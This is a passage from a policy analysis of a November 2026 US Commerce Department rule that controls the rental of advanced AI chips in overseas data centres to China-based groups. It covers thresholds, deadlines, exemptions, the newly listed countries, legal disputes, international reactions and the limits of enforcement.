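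The calculation assumes that all customers from D:5 countries and Macau count together towards the threshold. The word "aggregate" in the threshold supports this reading, but BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which could mean that each customer has its own allowance. In that case, neither Chinese company in the example would exceed it. A careful operator would count these customers together until BIS says otherwise.

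BIS describes the requirement as covering chips destined for a data centre that will provide enough computing power to cross the threshold, so a supplier may need a licence even for new servers meant for the German carmaker, not just for those the Chinese customers use. This gives the operator a strong reason to turn the Beijing developer away or serve it from a separate building.

The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so using a third party would not by itself exempt a rental from the control. Tencent reportedly used one in its contract for chips in Osaka.

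BIS will review applications case by case, but a Chinese group's own subsidiary still faces a presumption of denial if it tries to buy the same chips for a data centre in Osaka. A Chinese group therefore has a better chance of getting permission to rent chips abroad than to own them there, perhaps because BIS can impose conditions on the operator and the operator can cut the customer off.

### Later changes of use

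The rule also covers an operator that buys chips for local customers and later finds a Chinese one. Suppose the Japanese company buys 2,000 B200s in January 2027 to serve Japanese universities, and in June it begins renting 500 of them to a company in Shanghai. The 500 chips come to 18 million TPP, so it needs a licence in June, although its supplier did not need one in January.

The duty falls on the data centre's owner or operator, or on anyone else who makes the transfer. Morrison Foerster note that it applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. For example, a company that buys used servers from a bankrupt competitor must check its customers just as the first owner had to.

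The rule also has no minimum share of American content, so the usual 25 percent test does not apply. Suppose a European firm sells a complete computing centre, including cooling and power equipment, and the Nvidia chips make up a fifth of the price. The firm cannot rely on that low share to avoid the control if it knows the centre will serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

### Existing rentals and the 90-day deadline

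Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese groups have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A pending application is not enough. Since a decision can take 90 days or more, an operator that waits until January to apply may not get an answer in time.

An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests that BIS is relying mainly on the operator's need for more chips to enforce the rule. The threat is serious for a company that plans to expand or wants Nvidia's next generation of chips. It matters less to an operator that has all the chips it needs and one Chinese tenant on a long contract, although BIS could also add such a company to the Entity List, which would make spare parts hard to get.

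BIS gave shipments that were already on their way a separate period of 30 days, subject to conditions.

### The exemption for recommendation systems

The licence requirement on rentals does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Large Chinese internet companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba could benefit greatly, since recommendations are central to their businesses.

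The exemption is sensible in principle but hard to check. Chips used to recommend videos during the day can train a language model at night, and an operator that rents out bare machines may not see what its customers run on them. Switching to training would be a change of use that could require a licence, but the operator would first have to notice it. The exemption's boundary is also unclear if a company builds its recommendation system on a large language model that can do other work.

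### Five more countries

The second licence requirement depends on where the chips are going. Sellers now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS said these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Southeast Asian countries are an obvious choice after the Megaspeed affair and the criminal cases involving Singapore and Malaysia. Brazil is harder to explain, since it plays no part in the best-known cases. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, so BIS could respond if smugglers moved elsewhere.

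This requirement does not apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the supplier reports the transaction to BIS. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. The exclusion does not cover the control on rentals, so an American cloud company in Malaysia that serves a large Chinese customer is subject to the same rental control as a Malaysian one.

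The table shows how the requirements apply to an order of 1,000 H100s (15.8 million TPP) if no party is on the Entity List and the data centre has no other chips.

| Data centre | Who rents or uses the chips | Licence needed since 19 November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian companies | Yes, because of the destination |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | Malaysian companies | No, but the supplier must report |
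| American-owned, in Malaysia | A Beijing group rents them all | Yes, because of the use |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | Japanese companies | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | A Beijing group rents 500 | No, because 500 H100s are below the threshold |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | A Beijing group rents them all | Yes, because of the use |
| Owned by a Beijing group, in Japan | The group itself | Yes, under the headquarters test |

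The first two rows give American cloud companies an advantage over their Malaysian competitors, which may wait three months for permission to install the same servers. The case for the exclusion is that American investigators can demand records from an American parent company without another government's help. But that does not make a Malaysian university's data centre more dangerous than an American-owned one next door, and many in the region will see the difference as a trade preference.

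The exclusion depends on who receives the chips, not who sells them, so Aivres, the Californian server maker, could not have used it to supply Megaspeed in Malaysia.

### Chip factories and their customers

The rule also changes the foundry controls of January 2025, which BIS set out in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under those controls, factories had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise, for example with a low transistor count. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit of 30 billion transistors was due to rise to 35 billion for deliveries in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

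BIS has now reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption for designers it has not approved or authorised. The change applies if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in a place for which AI chips need a licence. BIS said it wanted "critical oversight" of companies in those places that use advanced factories in other countries.

The Sophgo case, in which TSMC made dies for a Chinese designer and Huawei ended up with them, shows why. A smuggler who wanted to repeat this could have set up a design company in Singapore or Malaysia instead of Beijing. Adding Singapore to the list of countries that need a licence for chips also puts its chip designers under closer scrutiny. This burdens honest designers too, since a Singaporean firm that wants TSMC to make a processor for network equipment may now need BIS's approval, even if nobody could use the chip to train a large model.

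### The formal end of the Diffusion Rule

BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months, so sellers had to guess which parts still applied. The new rule removes most of that text, including the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and category 4E091, which covered the weights of advanced AI models. It also restores the earlier licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

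Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept two pieces: a licence exception for manufacturing advanced chips, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The control on rentals depends heavily on the second. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese company may build them into servers and ship them straight to Osaka. The worldwide scope makes such chips subject to US law wherever they go. Without it, BIS might have no authority over a server that never passed through the United States.

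BIS now controls the supply of chips to a data centre where a Chinese company might train a model, but with the end of category 4E091 it no longer has a specific control on the finished weights. A company that trains a model below the threshold, or finishes before the 90 days run out, can ordinarily copy the weights to China.

### Renting is still not an export

BIS requires a licence to send a chip to a data centre, or to change how someone uses it there, if the data centre will rent the chip to a group based in China. BIS did not declare that renting out a chip counts as exporting it, so its 2009 position on cloud computing still partly applies.

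By regulating the chips, BIS avoided having to argue that a service is an export after almost eighteen years of saying the opposite. ECRA plainly allows BIS to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, and it has long allowed controls that depend on what the goods are for, but it does not mention remote access.

But the rule can only apply where someone moves a chip or changes its use.

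| Event | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships chips to Osaka for rental to a Shanghai company | Yes, as an export or reexport |
| The Osaka data centre moves installed chips from Japanese customers to the Shanghai company | Yes, as an in-country transfer |
| The Osaka data centre continues a rental that began in 2025 | BIS requires a licence by 17 February 2027, but it is less clear what the export or transfer would be |
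| A data centre in Virginia rents chips to the Shanghai company | No, because the chips are in the United States and stay there |

A sale to a data centre in Virginia is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country, which explains the last row. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Malaysia could therefore try to rent chips in the United States, unless another control prevented it. This is an odd result for a rule intended to stop Chinese groups from using advanced chips remotely, although American authorities could investigate a provider in the United States more easily, and BIS could warn it about military customers.

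### Chips already installed, and deals already made

The third row in the table matters most in practice, because Chinese companies had already arranged to rent a large number of chips before BIS acted. The new rule cannot easily make lawful deliveries from 2025 unlawful retroactively. But BIS can refuse future chips to an operator that keeps serving its Chinese customers without a licence, which will probably persuade most large operators to apply for one.

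BIS may also believe that some of the earlier deals were unlawful when the parties made them. Morrison Foerster say the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past data centre projects that gave Chinese groups remote access. In the rule's introduction, BIS describes existing law as requiring a licence to supply advanced chips "for" companies based in a D:5 country or Macau. A broad reading of "for" might include chips that an Indonesian company bought to serve a single Chinese tenant, while a narrow reading includes only chips that the Chinese company itself receives.

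The narrow reading seems stronger. Lawyers at the firm Wiley say that before this rule, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the hardware itself would need a licence. BIS had told companies much the same in its 2009 and 2014 opinions. BIS also describes the November restrictions as new and gives existing services time to comply. Neither fits well with the idea that the services were already illegal. A supplier could still be liable for an earlier sale if the Chinese customer really took control of the chips, or if the work was for military intelligence, because older rules covered those cases.

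The dispute could be expensive because the deals reported in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia involve tens of thousands of chips. Investigators could use a broad reading of the rules to put pressure on Nvidia, the server makers and the data centres. Companies that relied on BIS's published opinions would have a good defence, but they might have to argue it in court.

A statute would still be useful, although the rule makes it less urgent. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS directly license the use of chips over a network, so BIS's rules could cover a data centre in Virginia or a rental that began before November 2026. A law would also be harder to drop in trade talks. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule six weeks after issuing it, and nothing in the November rule prevents the administration from suspending it too.

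### Who wrote the rule

BIS said in its press release announcing the rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. Agencies often consult each other on export controls, but they do not normally tell the public that another body wrote their regulation. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

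BIS did not explain in the announcement why it wanted this known. It may have wanted to give credit, or to distance itself from a rule it would have written differently. Treasury's part is easier to understand. The Treasury Secretary had been the first to announce the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in 2025, and a department involved in the bargaining with China would want a say over a control China was likely to resent.

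The account also does not fit easily with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which cited two people familiar with the process. It described Commerce as finishing the rule and suggested that this could help the department answer its critics. Both accounts could be true if BIS drafted a version and others then rewrote it. Who wrote the rule matters somewhat in practice, because BIS will have to answer companies' questions about terms its staff may not have chosen, such as "linked data centres".

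BIS issued the rule when chip smuggling was drawing much attention. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS released the 132-page rule without advance notice or a chance to comment beforehand, which ECRA permits. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect and four weeks before the deadline for existing rentals. Morrison Foerster says the main points for industry to raise are the size of the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

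### Reactions in Washington, Southeast Asia and China

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, welcomed the rule as an important step towards closing loopholes. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he also said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" to China. This is true of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but BIS had been willing since January to consider sales of the H200, which is faster than any chip China could legally buy in 2024.

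Malaysia has attracted almost $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and analysts warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless said on 18 November that operators should comply with the US rules. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the government was asking Washington for details and would notify 117 approved data centre projects once it officially received the requirements.

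Malaysia was also investigating alleged reexports of chips. A year earlier, its trade ministry had said it saw no clear evidence of violations in the Megaspeed case. The change may partly be a response to the rule's threats against governments. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it might impose import restrictions, require more licences or lower a country's status in the export control system. It could also list the companies involved or temporarily ban exports to them.

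Singapore's government was more concerned with its reputation. It called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). She seems to have been asking for easier licensing of companies that Singapore can vouch for. Teo also said her government was talking to American officials and that its own investigation of Megaspeed was continuing (Stan 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*).

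American cloud companies can keep building in all five countries without individual licences, and local companies can still apply for them. Garekar's warning in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) that the crackdown could "snuff out" the region's data centre boom therefore looks too pessimistic, though that outcome is possible. The danger is greatest for operators that planned around one or two large Chinese tenants, and nobody has published a reliable figure for their share of the region's capacity.

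China has responded more mildly than it did to the Affiliates Rule, at least in minerals trade. Eight days after BIS announced the control on rentals, China extended its suspension of restrictions on gallium, germanium and other materials. The extension lasts only until late January 2027, so China could still bring the rule into the negotiations.

### Finding the customer behind the rental

Under the headquarters test, a chip supplier has to know who its customer's parent company is. The control on rentals means it must also know who rents computing power from that customer, who those tenants' parent companies are, and roughly how much each tenant will use. BIS requires suppliers, factories and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control. A supplier can ask for a list of tenants and a written promise, but it has few ways to check either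 after delivery.

The data centre's operator is better placed to know who its customers are, because it bills them, but it also has a financial reason not to look closely. A Chinese developer that expected difficulty renting directly could rent through a locally owned company in Singapore, and an operator that asked few questions might truthfully say that it had no Chinese customers on record. The ban on self-blinding, or deliberately avoiding information about a customer, applies to such an operator, but BIS would have to show what the operator avoided learning.

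An inspector would also need different evidence from the kind used in smuggling cases. Counting servers in Osaka shows whether they are still there, but to find out who uses them, the inspector would have to examine contracts, payments and network traffic records, and perhaps compare them with how busy the chips are. BIS has very few officers in the region to do this work, and the rule does not provide more.

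The rule is likely to stop or expose many of the largest rentals. A cluster of 36,000 Blackwell chips costs more than a billion dollars, takes up a large building and needs a steady supply of replacement parts, so the operator, the server maker and Nvidia all have a good idea of who is paying for it. These companies also have valuable business to lose. A few hundred chips rented through a front company, however, may go unnoticed for years.

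The November 2026 rule lets BIS learn from licence applications which data centres abroad want to provide large amounts of computing power to groups based in China, and who is buying AI chips in five more countries. BIS also receives reports on chips going to American-owned companies in those countries. It cannot routinely see rentals below the threshold, Chinese customers hidden behind companies in other countries, or computing power that Chinese groups rent from data centres inside the United States.
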